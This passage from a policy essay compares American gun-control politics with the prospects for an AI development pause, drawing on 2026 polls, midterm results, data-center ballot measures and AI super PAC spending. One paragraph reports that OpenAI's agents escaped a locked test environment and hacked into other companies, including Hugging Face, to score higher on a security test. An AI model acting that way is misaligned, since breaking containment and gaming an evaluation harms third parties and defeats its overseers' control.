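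Florida is an exception to the party pattern. In March 2018, three weeks after a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, the state's Republican legislature raised the minimum age for buying any gun to 21, banned devices that make rifles fire faster and created a red-flag law. The bill also let trained school staff carry guns. House Republicans voted for it by 57 to 19, House Democrats voted against it by 31 to 10, and the Republican governor, Rick Scott, signed it. So Republicans can supply most of the votes for gun restrictions, at least after a massacre in their own state and when the bill leaves private sales alone.

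Maine also changed its law after a massacre. In 2016, its voters had rejected background checks on most private sales. In April 2024, six months after the Lewiston shooting, its Democratic legislature required checks for sales at gun shows and sales of advertised guns. This was close to what Manchin and Toomey had proposed nationally.

### A shocking event, a narrower bill or organized supporters?

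The exceptions might have passed because of a shocking event, a narrower bill or organized supporters. But some of the bills that failed had these advantages too, as the table shows for the first two.

| Measure | Mass shooting beforehand | New rule for an ordinary owner selling a gun | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brady Act, 1993 | None that prompted the bill | None | Became law |
| Manchin-Toomey, 2013 | Sandy Hook, 4 months | Check at gun shows or if advertised | Failed with 54 votes |
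| Gun-trafficking amendment, 2013 | Sandy Hook, 4 months | None | Failed with 58 votes |
| Senate amendment, 2016 | Pulse nightclub, 8 days | Check on nearly all sales | Failed with 44 votes |
| Florida law, 2018 | Parkland, 3 weeks | None | Became law |
| Safer Communities Act, 2022 | Uvalde, 1 month | None | Became law |
| Maine law, 2024 | Lewiston, 6 months | Check at gun shows or if advertised | Became law |

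A mass shooting is not enough to get a gun law passed, since the 2016 amendment failed eight days after what was then the deadliest one in modern American history. The Brady Act shows that a mass shooting isn't always necessary. But the 2022 negotiators began their talks the day after the Uvalde shooting, and Cornyn had joined gun talks after earlier mass shootings in Texas, as the Associated Press notes. A shooting probably prompts legislators to negotiate without determining what they will accept.

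The bills that passed differ more clearly from those that failed in what they required. None of the federal or Florida laws in the table made ordinary owners get a background check on the buyer before selling a gun to a neighbor or a stranger. The new restrictions in 2022 fell mostly on young buyers, convicted abusers and traffickers, few of whom were likely to organize against a senator. The NRA could still object on principle, but it had less to warn a typical member about.

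This explanation is partly circular. Negotiators drop whatever would lose them too many votes, so any bill that passes the Senate will look narrow afterwards. Narrow bills can also fail. The 2013 trafficking amendment placed no requirements on law-abiding private sellers, yet it fell two votes short. Congress later adopted a similar measure as part of the 2022 law.

The organized groups' contribution is harder to judge. Republican support in 2022 came mostly from senators with no election coming up, which suggests that they felt freer to ignore gun-rights voters. If Republicans had feared gun-control voters, those running that year should have been the most willing to vote yes.

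Everytown may have helped more by accepting a compromise. In 1999, many gun-control supporters in the House voted against a gun-show bill they considered too weak, and it failed. In 2022, Everytown endorsed a bill without universal background checks, and it became law with the vote of every Democrat in Congress.

But accepting a narrow law could make the next one harder to pass. Two years after the compromise, ATF issued a rule that used the law's new definition of a dealer to try to require background checks on many more private sales. A federal court threw out the rule. Charles Grassley had warned in 2013 that gun-control supporters would treat a modest law as a first step. Republicans now have a recent reason to doubt promises that a future bill would leave private sellers alone.

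## How many people want an AI pause, and how much does it affect their votes?

In late September 2026, 30 percent of Americans wanted AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down. After the November midterm elections, only 1 percent of voters in one poll named AI as the reason for their vote. A pause is therefore much less popular in polls than background checks, and few people choose candidates because of any AI issue.

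### Regulate, slow down, pause or ban?

News reports often treat four different demands as one. Regulating AI could mean requiring safety tests while development continues at full speed. Slowing AI would make the same work take longer, and a pause would stop work on more powerful systems. The fourth is a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that would far surpass people at nearly every mental task, until its developers can show that it is safe. A person could support such a ban and still want today's chatbots to improve as fast as possible.

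Regulation is by far the most popular option. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 91 percent of adults called guardrails for AI important, and 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development." Support was lower in Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, where 64 percent of likely voters said the government needs to regulate AI and 26 percent preferred to leave it to the free market. Some people evidently support safety standards but not government regulation, much as some support background checks but not stricter gun laws.

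Fewer people favor slowing AI down, at least when they can easily say they aren't sure. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 percent said slowing AI development would be a good thing, 13 percent said it would be a bad thing, and the remaining third were unsure or didn't answer (Lange 2026, *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). Later that month, 64 percent told the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC) that AI was developing "too fast," 27 percent said the pace was about right, and 8 percent said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Some people who think AI is developing too fast may not want a law to slow it.

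Quinnipiac asked most directly about a pause. It gave people four options for what American AI companies should do, and 30 percent chose "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated." Another 47 percent chose slowing down instead, but some of them might still vote for a pause if the only alternative were to carry on as before. Support for an actual pause bill could therefore start anywhere between 30 and 77 percent, depending on what people compare it with.

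Campaigners more often quote a figure of 64 percent, which is about superintelligence. It combines people who thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable with people who thought it should never be developed. The figure comes from a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, paid for and published in October 2025. The institute also released an open letter that month calling for a ban on superintelligence.

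An advocacy group's poll can be accurate, but the sponsor chooses the question, and few people would say they want a machine smarter than themselves before anyone has proved it safe. This poll's 64 percent result is also easy to confuse with the AP-NORC result on AI's speed and the Rasmussen result on regulation, which are both 64 percent. None of the three results measures support for a pause.

| Demand | What people agreed with | Support | Poll |
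|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate | Companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows AI | 86% | Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026 |
| Regulate | The government needs to regulate AI | 64% | Rasmussen Reports, 2026 |
| Slow down | Slowing AI development would be a good thing | 55% | Reuters/Ipsos, 2026 |
| Slow down or pause | Companies should slow down or stop | 77% | Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026 |
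| Pause | Companies should stop until the safety of their systems can be evaluated | 30% | Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026 |
| Ban superintelligence | No superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever | 64% | Future of Life Institute, 2025 |

### How much AI mattered in the 2026 midterms

In another Reuters/Ipsos poll, in early October, 57 percent of registered voters said that the Trump administration was not taking the risks of AI seriously enough or at all, and 54 percent said the same of Congress, according to International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026). Eighty-four percent saw AI as a threat to American workers, more than saw foreign competition or illegal immigration as one. 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the same poll, adds that 62 percent worried that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future.

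Voters gave other issues more weight than AI. Gallup found in October that the economy, health care and the war with Iran were voters' top priorities (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). In Pew's October survey, 84 percent of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). In an AP-NORC survey that month, 35 percent of adults counted AI among the most important issues in their vote, compared with 85 percent for the economy and 64 percent for the Iran war (EconoTimes, 2026, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*).

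AI did much worse when voters had to say what had decided their vote. Brent Buchanan, whose Republican firm Cygnal polled voters after the election, said AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Yet when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, people put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

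| Poll in 2026 | Question | Result for AI | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, October | Is it among the most important issues in your vote? | 35% | Economy, 85% |
| Gallup, October | Is it extremely important to your vote? | 30% (data-center construction) | Iran, 47% |
| Cygnal, November | What drove your vote? | 1% | Last of the options |

The results differ mainly because people can call many issues important but can pick only one as the most important. In May, Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) found that 1 percent of likely voters in closely contested districts named AI as the top priority for Congress. Housing also got 1 percent and the conflict with Iran got 2 percent, so a low share doesn't mean that Americans don't care about an issue. But the 1 percent is a better guide than the 35 percent to what a senator would lose by opposing an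 AI bill.

One percent could still decide a very close race. If those voters all wanted slower AI and switched from a senator to her challenger, her margin would shrink by two points. But Cygnal's figure may include people who like AI and people who would have voted the same way anyway, so fewer votes were probably at stake.

After the Uvalde shooting in May 2022, 55 percent of voters told Gallup that gun policy was extremely important to their vote in that year's midterms, tying it with the economy. Four months later the figure had fallen to 38 percent, still above the 30 percent who said the same about data centers in October 2026. A serious AI accident might make AI matter to voters as suddenly, but the drop after Uvalde suggests that supporters of a pause would have only a few months to take advantage of it.

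Congressional staff did not expect AI to matter much to voters. *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), Punchbowl News' spring survey of senior staffers, found that 6 percent expected AI or data centers to be among the three most important issues in the midterms, compared with 93 percent for inflation and the cost of living. Democratic and Republican staffers gave nearly the same answers. According to 商傳媒, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo considers AI important but thinks it is not most Americans' top concern, and should not be.

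People who dislike AI report stronger feelings than people who like it. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) describes an October poll in which 17 percent of adults called AI extremely bad for society and 2 percent extremely good. These feelings may not lead to political action for a pause, since gun-control supporters also reported stronger feelings than their opponents for decades while doing less about them. To find out whether a pause has single-issue voters, pollsters would have to ask whether people would reject a candidate over it, as Pew did about guns in 2013.

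### Forty out of 41 data-center votes

Voters could act on AI more directly where data centers, the large buildings full of computers that run it, were on the ballot. The side opposing development won 40 of the 41 local contests on November 3, 2026. Voters approved 27 measures to limit data centers or express opposition to them, and rejected 13 measures in favor of them (Bonatesta 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*).

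The 27 included five complete bans and 12 partial ones, some of which applied only to large facilities. Three places in Maine approved six-month moratoriums. Others tightened zoning, or required voter approval for big projects or financial guarantees from developers who wanted tax breaks. Four of the 13 rejected measures would have rezoned land in Wilmington, Ohio. The only vote that favored data centers was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a plan to require reviews of data centers and certain other developments. Six local votes earlier in the year had all gone against data centers too.

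The 40-to-1 result exaggerates how united the country is. Nine of the 41 measures were non-binding, and 21 were in Ohio (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Places where residents were already angry were also more likely to hold a vote. But the results agree with national polls. Quinnipiac found that 72 percent of adults opposed an AI data center in their community and 21 percent supported one.

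Background checks polled even better before the 2016 ballot measures in Maine and Nevada, but lost in Maine and barely passed in Nevada. Opposition to data centers seems to have held up much better. Party may be part of the reason. Support for background checks closely followed the presidential vote, but Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, told a Newsweek webinar that the places that restricted data centers showed little difference between Democrats and Republicans.

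Status quo bias hurts most ballot measures, but it may have helped these data center measures. Banning data centers in a town that has none changes the law but not the town, so a cautious voter could both approve a ban and reject a rezoning to keep the town as it is.

### Why a building is easier to oppose than a technology

Trapnell reports that people objected to data centers' demand for water and electricity, the land they take up, and the noise of their cooling systems and generators. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, connects the results to anger about utility costs and pollution, and to campaigns that Black environmental organizers had run for years. The 40 victories therefore can't simply be counted as votes for slowing AI, though some voters probably meant them that way.

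Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, said that "AI faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address." A neighbor can see and hear a data center, or notice its effect on her electricity bill. She knows which company wants to build it and which council can refuse permission. If her side wins, the data center isn't built and she benefits at once.

An AI pause has none of these advantages. It would protect people from harms that most of them have not experienced, and if it worked, they would never see what it had prevented. Everyone would benefit, including people who did nothing to get the pause adopted. Gun-control groups struggled to recruit volunteers for the same reason. No town council can order a pause either, so supporters would have to persuade Congress, over which one person's vote has very little influence.

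Companies could also meet the neighbors' demands without slowing AI development. A developer that builds its own power plant and locates the data center in empty desert would resolve most complaints about bills and noise, but the computers inside would train new AI systems just as fast. When a town bans a data center, the developer may build it elsewhere.

Data centers do seem to attract some wider unease about AI. Mills recounts that people in Buchanan's focus groups called them "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works," and some wondered whether companies would use them for surveillance. Persily thought anxiety about AI influenced how people saw the buildings, though he did not dismiss their worries about water and electricity. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard voters complain less about any one thing AI had done than about a world changing too fast and slipping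 out of their control.

Opposition to data centers also extends beyond people who live near one. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on building new ones. In the poll that ABC News describes, about two-thirds of Americans opposed new data centers anywhere in the country. A national ban on construction would slow AI development because companies need the computers. Campaigners might therefore get part of what they want from a pause by asking for something people already vote for.

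Politicians have noticed the opposition. Sherrod Brown made data centers a central part of his successful Senate campaign in Ohio and called his Republican opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers." Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both became more skeptical of data centers as the election approached. Shapiro won and Abbott lost. Their shift resembles the election proximity effect in the Senate's gun votes, but two governors are weak evidence, and Mamo, who pointed out the shift, had not seen their private polls.

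### How far the parties divide over AI

Democrats worry more about AI than Republicans do and are more supportive of restricting it. The table shows results from three polls in September and October 2026. The "too fast" figures are approximate.

| View | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Gap between the parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government should regulate AI more strictly | 80% | – | 61% | 19 points |
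| AI is developing too fast | About 75% | – | About 50% | About 25 points |
| The government should limit data-center construction | 69% | 55% | 43% | 26 points |
| AI is bad for society | 63% | 58% | 47% | 16 points |
| AI brings a high risk of human extinction | 40% | 34% | 24% | 16 points |

These gaps between the parties are much smaller than the 57-point gap in 2018 on whether gun rights or gun control mattered more, but they are all larger than that year's 12-point gap on background checks for private and gun-show sales. Background checks got few Republican votes in Congress despite that agreement among voters, so the 61 percent support among Republicans for stricter AI regulation does not guarantee Republican votes for a bill.

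Pollsters disagree about which party has the advantage on AI. In September, Rasmussen found that Democrats had a significant advantage among likely voters. About a week later, AP-NORC polled all adults and found that about four in ten trusted neither party on AI, nearly two in ten trusted both equally, and the rest were divided between the two. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their party was better able to handle AI. In July, 51 percent of Americans said they didn't agree with either party's approach to AI policy, according to Katie Couric Media's *The First Big Poll of the 2026 Midterms Has Landed*.

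The samples and questions differ, so both results could be right. Rasmussen also found Democrats leading on national security around that time, so its September result on AI may reflect a good year for Democrats more than anything they had proposed. If many voters have not decided which party they trust on AI, then AI is not a party issue in the way guns are.

That could change quickly, because President Trump has come out in favor of fast AI development. He argues that slowing down would help China, and has called warnings about AI a "hoax." In the AP-NORC poll, 67 percent of adults disapproved of his handling of AI. But Republicans were more likely than Democrats to consider competing with China highly important, so his argument about China appeals to his own voters. Not everyone on the right agrees with him. Steve Bannon, a close Trump ally, has called for federal action on AI, as has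 Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont.

### How much support might a pause lose in a campaign?

Americans have not voted on an AI pause, so any answer has to be inferred from other issues. The gun measures in Washington, Nevada and Maine got 22 to 36 points less than polls had implied. If support for slowing or stopping AI fell from 77 percent by the same amount, it would be between 41 and 55 percent. The Future of Life Institute's 64 percent would fall to between 28 and 42 percent.

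The second estimate is probably too pessimistic, because polls tend to overstate support less for proposals that start out less popular. If support fell by 18 points, the gap Gallup found between background checks in general and the Senate's 2013 measure, 59 percent would support slowing or stopping AI and 46 percent would support a ban on superintelligence.

There are reasons to expect a smaller loss than on guns. Opponents of background checks could appeal to tens of millions of gun owners who already thought of themselves as a group. People who use AI at work so far have no such shared identity. Leaders of the largest AI companies have also called for a slowdown, which makes it harder to portray the idea as an attack on the industry by people who don't understand it. Most Americans have heard about those calls, so some of this support has already lasted through a public argument. In the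 Reuters/Ipsos poll on slowing AI, 73 percent thought it more important to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of the rest of the world, so the argument about China may be less persuasive to the public than it is in Washington.

Other evidence points to a larger loss. About a third of the people in that poll had no opinion on slowing AI down, and unsure voters tend to reject ballot measures. Half of Americans say AI is good for them personally, according to ABC News, and opponents could tell them that a pause would take something away. A pause bill would also need many more provisions than a background-check bill, to specify which systems count as powerful, who decides whether they are safe, what happens to a company that refuses to stop, and whether the pause ends if other countries do not join. Opponents could attack any of these provisions, or invent one, as they did in Nevada with the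 niece on the hunting trip. An ad saying that a pause would keep hospitals from getting a better cancer test might work just as well, even if the bill exempted medical AI.

On this evidence, independent safety standards would probably win a vote even after a hard campaign against them, since support could fall a long way from 86 percent and still be a majority. A slowdown could win or lose. A full pause would probably lose if the vote were held now, because only 30 percent prefer it to the alternatives, and most of the 47 percent who chose a slowdown would have to accept something stronger.

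## Who would be the intense minority in a fight over an AI pause, and what could its supporters do?

No large group of voters opposes limits on AI the way gun owners oppose gun control. The companies and investors who want AI to develop quickly have relied on lobbying and campaign money, and in November 2026 most of the candidates they backed in close races lost. The voters who have so far worked hardest on an AI-related issue oppose data centers, and it is unclear how many of them want a pause.

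Few writers have compared gun politics with AI politics directly. Shooting News Weekly's *The Authoritarian Mind*, written for gun owners, argues that a ban on AI would fail, as a ban on guns would, because somebody would develop the technology anyway. It still accepts some limits, such as not letting AI programs control dams, power plants or most weapons. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025) cites gun rights, along with civil rights and climate change, as a cause that campaigners got onto the political agenda by making it more salient. Neither work compares how much the voters on each side care, so that comparison has to be inferred.

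### Opponents with money but few voters

The NRA's donations to candidates were small, and it put most of its political effort into reaching gun owners who already cared about the issue. Opponents of AI regulation have worked mainly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

The largest AI super PAC, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single national set of AI rules that would override state laws (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its biggest donors. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, which makes the Claude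 models.

Both networks copied the crypto industry, which spent heavily in 2024 to help its allies and punish its critics. Eth explains in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape* that the donors have little need to change voters' minds about AI, because they want politicians to fear opposing them. Curi (2026) writes in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* that the two networks' ads largely avoided AI.

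The NRA's threat is different, because a gun owner who turns against a senator over a gun vote may oppose her for years without the NRA spending more. The AI industry has to pay for its ads again at the next election, because voters who turn against her over an ad about something else have no lasting quarrel with her over AI.

The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary for a New York City House seat in June 2026. Alex Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so even if Leading the Future's spending caused Bores's defeat, it did not replace him with an opponent of regulation. The spending may still have frightened other legislators, who saw how much opposition they could face for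 writing an AI law.

The networks were more cautious after that. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future put most of its general-election money into safe seats. The next table shows how AI groups did in competitive races, using results from *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Some of the money went to the primaries in those races.

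| Race | AI group | What it spent | Did its side win in November? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future | At least $4.1 million for Darline Graham (R) | No |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | No |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | No |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | No |
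| Kansas Senate | Alliance for a Better Future and others | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | No |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) | No |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Yes |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) | No |
| North Carolina 1st District | Guardrails Alliance | $612,000 against Buckhout | Yes |
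| Colorado 8th District | Public First | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Yes |

Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative group whose Kansas ad promoted AI and warned about left-wing politicians regulating it. Guardrails Alliance wants stronger rules. But the results follow party more closely than AI policy. Seven of the eight Republicans these groups supported lost, as did both Republicans they attacked. Public First, which favors regulation, supported a Republican who lost in Alabama and opposed one who lost in Colorado. It was a good year for Democrats, so the table can't show that voters punished candidates for taking the industry's money.

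AI may have contributed to some of those losses. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow 2026) credits anger about data centers with helping Democrats win, and Graham's opponent in South Carolina called her "Data Center Darline." But only 1 percent of voters told the polling firm Cygnal that AI had driven their vote, so the direct effect was probably small outside very close races.

The super PACs' own win rates are even less informative. Fairshake, the largest crypto network, backed winners in 86 of 93 races, including all 74 where its candidate was a favorite but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive (White 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). The NRA's policy of endorsing pro-gun incumbents similarly improves its record.

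OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) suggested after the June primaries that the money may even have helped the other side by making AI more visible to voters.

Opponents of a pause might not need a voting bloc, though. AI development continues unless the government stops it, so they need only 41 senators or a presidential veto to block a pause bill. President Trump already favors fast development. Lobbying could be enough to keep these politicians on their side as long as few voters care about the issue.

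### Could AI users become a voting bloc?

The conservative magazine City Journal divides voters into political "tribes" and estimates that the tribes favorable to AI make up 30 percent of the electorate. Adding a group of suburban, college-educated voters who are slightly cool toward AI brings the total to about 42 percent. That is more people than own guns, but people who like AI won't necessarily choose a senator because of it.

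A gun owner knows what a background-check law would change for him. Under a pause on more powerful systems, people would keep the AI they already use and lose only improvements they have not yet seen. A pause should therefore anger users less than a ban on existing systems would. A campaign to stop data centers could anger them more than a pause would, because a shortage of computers might make today's AI slower or more expensive.

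AI users also have no group like the NRA to give them a shared political identity. But many of them open a chatbot every day, and AI companies could use it to ask them to write to Congress. Some would probably do so, but others would notice that a business was asking them to protect its profits. The request would also be awkward for companies whose leaders have called for a slowdown.

Seriously ill people might feel the loss from a pause more personally than anyone else. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) recalls that he started out as a biologist hoping to find better treatments for diseases, including ones that had affected his family. He came to believe that AI would be the most effective way to speed up that work. A patient who agrees with him has much more at stake in a pause than most gun owners have in a background check.

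Patients hoping for treatments failed to win federal funding for most embryonic stem cell research in the early 2000s, even though majorities supported it. But they needed the government to change its policy, whereas in a fight over a pause they would be defending existing policy, which is easier. An exemption for medical AI might satisfy some of them, if they believed that medical progress did not depend on the general systems a pause would stop.

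### The people who might work for a pause

PauseAI is the largest international group campaigning on the risk of human extinction from AI. Its biggest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay for AI safety campaigners. For comparison, American gun-control groups had up to 268,000 members in the early 2000s, and Kristin Goss considered that movement strikingly small.

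Holly Elmore founded PauseAI US, a separate organization, after seeing ChatGPT hold a conversation and quitting her job in another field. In *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, Elmore (2025) describes her strategy of recruiting people one at a time through petitions, volunteering and difficult conversations. She wants them to understand the issue well enough to act on it themselves. The NRA also gave its members a way of seeing politics that outlasted any one bill, though it had the advantage of a magazine and millions of members.

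Warning about extinction may be a poor way to recruit people. The essay on PauseAI's protest cites a randomized trial by Social Change Lab, in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and reported how willing they were to act. Extinction came last, scoring 14 out of 100. The trial measured intentions rather than action, but its result fits the low turnout in London.

Opponents of data centers turn out in much larger numbers. Some town halls about data centers have had to move outdoors because of the crowds, as *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* also notes. In Hill's model, giving up an evening for a zoning meeting is the kind of sacrifice that shows politicians a person really cares. If these voters came to support national limits on AI, the intense minority would favor restriction. It already does on the environment, where Republican senators cast slightly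 more pro-environment votes near elections.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues for a broader coalition of this kind. It connects widespread worries about job loss, cyberattacks and surveillance with researchers' fears that people will lose control of AI. But members of the coalition could be satisfied separately. A town's residents may stop caring once the developer goes elsewhere, and a worker may accept retraining or a larger unemployment benefit.

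AI company employees are a much smaller group, but legislators may take their technical judgment seriously. On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier," which had 1,324 signatures by early August (Willison, 2026). The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. They did not call for a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Nolan (2026) writes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted to make a slowdown possible "if it ever becomes necessary."

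*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a first-day count in which signers made up 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's, including its AI laboratory, DeepMind. Signing probably carried little risk for Anthropic's employees, since Amodei signed too. Resigning is a stronger signal, and Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September. Coxon said that people building these systems sincerely believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026).

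Some politicians have begun to listen. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* counts 40 members of Congress who have publicly discussed human-level AI or losing control of it, up from a handful in early 2023. Abdul El-Sayed, who won Michigan's Senate seat in November with Guardrails Alliance's support, wants to ban superintelligence and called AI the most important issue of the election. His victory shows that a candidate can support such a ban and win a competitive state, but in such a good year for Democrats, he might have won without supporting it.

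### Company leaders who want to slow down but not stop

Gun-rights groups opposed Manchin-Toomey almost as one. The AI industry is much more divided over slowing down.

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, to score higher on a security test. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said companies might have to slow AI development so society could adapt.

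In September, Amodei published an essay calling for AI's capabilities to improve more slowly. Trent notes that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, agreed within hours. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in November he proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. After building a much stronger model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

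David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture," Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes an industry getting the government to write rules that serve the industry's interests, often by keeping out competitors. The worry is reasonable, because large companies can afford tests and waiting periods that might ruin a smaller rival. But the plan would also delay Anthropic's models, and whether it would make AI safer doesn't depend on Amodei's motives.

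Some critics of the industry distrust the proposal too. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely but doesn't think the industry should police itself. He notes that Amodei wanted to slow a race his own company was winning.

The gun case suggests two more reasons for pause supporters to be careful with these allies. The NRA called checks at gun shows reasonable in 1999 and later campaigned against them. Company leaders could similarly change their minds once a specific bill appears. An opponent's alternative can also replace the original demand, as the NRA's instant check eventually replaced the Brady bill's waiting period. A law based on Amodei's plan might be a step toward a pause, or it might persuade members of Congress that they had dealt with the problem.

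The table compares the two issues point by point.

| | Expanded background checks | AI pause |
|---|---|---|
| Voters who would punish a politician for supporting it | Gun owners, whom the NRA organized for decades | No organized bloc yet |
| Opponents' other strengths | Nearly every Republican in Congress | Company money and lobbying, and President Trump |
| What an ordinary opponent would lose | The freedom to sell a gun privately without a check | Future improvements, possibly including medical ones |
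| Most committed supporters | Bereaved families, shooting survivors and groups such as Everytown | A small pause movement, some AI researchers, and perhaps data-center opponents |
| Position of organized gun groups or AI companies | Mostly opposed | Several leaders favor slowing down, but Amodei opposes a general pause |
| Party division among politicians | Nearly complete | Still forming |
| What one state can do | Require checks within its borders | Regulate companies, but not stop development elsewhere |

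### Making supporters vote on the issue

Pause supporters could need fewer single-issue voters than gun-control supporters do, because there is no opposing bloc to match. Suppose 2 percent of a state's voters would switch from a senator to her challenger if she opposed a pause, and nobody would switch the other way. Opposing it would reduce her margin by four percentage points. In the earlier invented gun example, supporters of background checks needed 6 percent of all voters just to cancel out their opponents.

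To have this effect, voters would need to know how each politician had voted. The NRA told them with letter grades. A pause group could do the same, though it would first need roll-call votes or written pledges to grade. Primaries would be a good place to start, because a committed minority has more weight in them. *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* argues for concentrating on the next presidential race, though it acknowledges that AI, while widely disliked, has little effect on most votes.

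Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, makes the main argument against this strategy in *Seductive Salience*. He expects politicians to attach a prominent AI issue to whatever they already campaign on. Bernie Sanders, for instance, fits AI into his case against large corporations. Opinion on AI would then depend more on the economy and the national mood than on what the technology does. Leicht thinks that safety rules for the most advanced systems need too much precision to survive this kind of politics, and that a popular movement for a pause would fail. He would rather have companies and safety advocates quietly work out a compromise.

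Leicht considers the objection that companies have no reason to compromise if the public isn't paying attention. He answers that the prospect of public anger later should be enough to make them deal now. The Brady Act and the 2022 gun law support the objection. Quiet bargaining helped produce both compromises, but they came after years of public campaigning had made the issue hard to ignore. The 2022 talks also followed a massacre that put guns at the top of the news.

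Still, more committed supporters do not guarantee a law. By 2018, gun-control supporters were contacting officials about as often as gun-rights supporters, but the Senate had not passed background checks. The best time for pause supporters to build a voting bloc may be before their opponents have one and before the parties have settled their positions.

### Keeping AI out of party conflict

The Brady Act passed with the votes of 16 Republican senators, while Manchin-Toomey failed with only four. That difference is the best evidence that a pause's supporters should keep it from becoming a Democratic cause. Even after their gains in November, Democrats will need at least four votes from outside the party to end a filibuster, and many more to override a Trump veto.

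AI still has critics in both parties. Leicht lists Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who opposes large technology companies, alongside Sanders. A campaign could ask politicians from each party to introduce a bill together, and choose spokespeople whom voters in both parties trust. It could also endorse candidates from both parties, as the NRA did before its alliance with the Republicans. Supporting both parties won't be enough by itself. Leading the Future and Public First both have an arm for each party, but most of the Republicans whom AI groups backed in close races lost.

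The argument for choosing a party is that it would supply people, money and energy, as Goss and Lacombe think polarization did for gun control. In *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) want political leaders to take a much stronger stand on AI. A party that did so might make voters care about the issue faster than PauseAI could.

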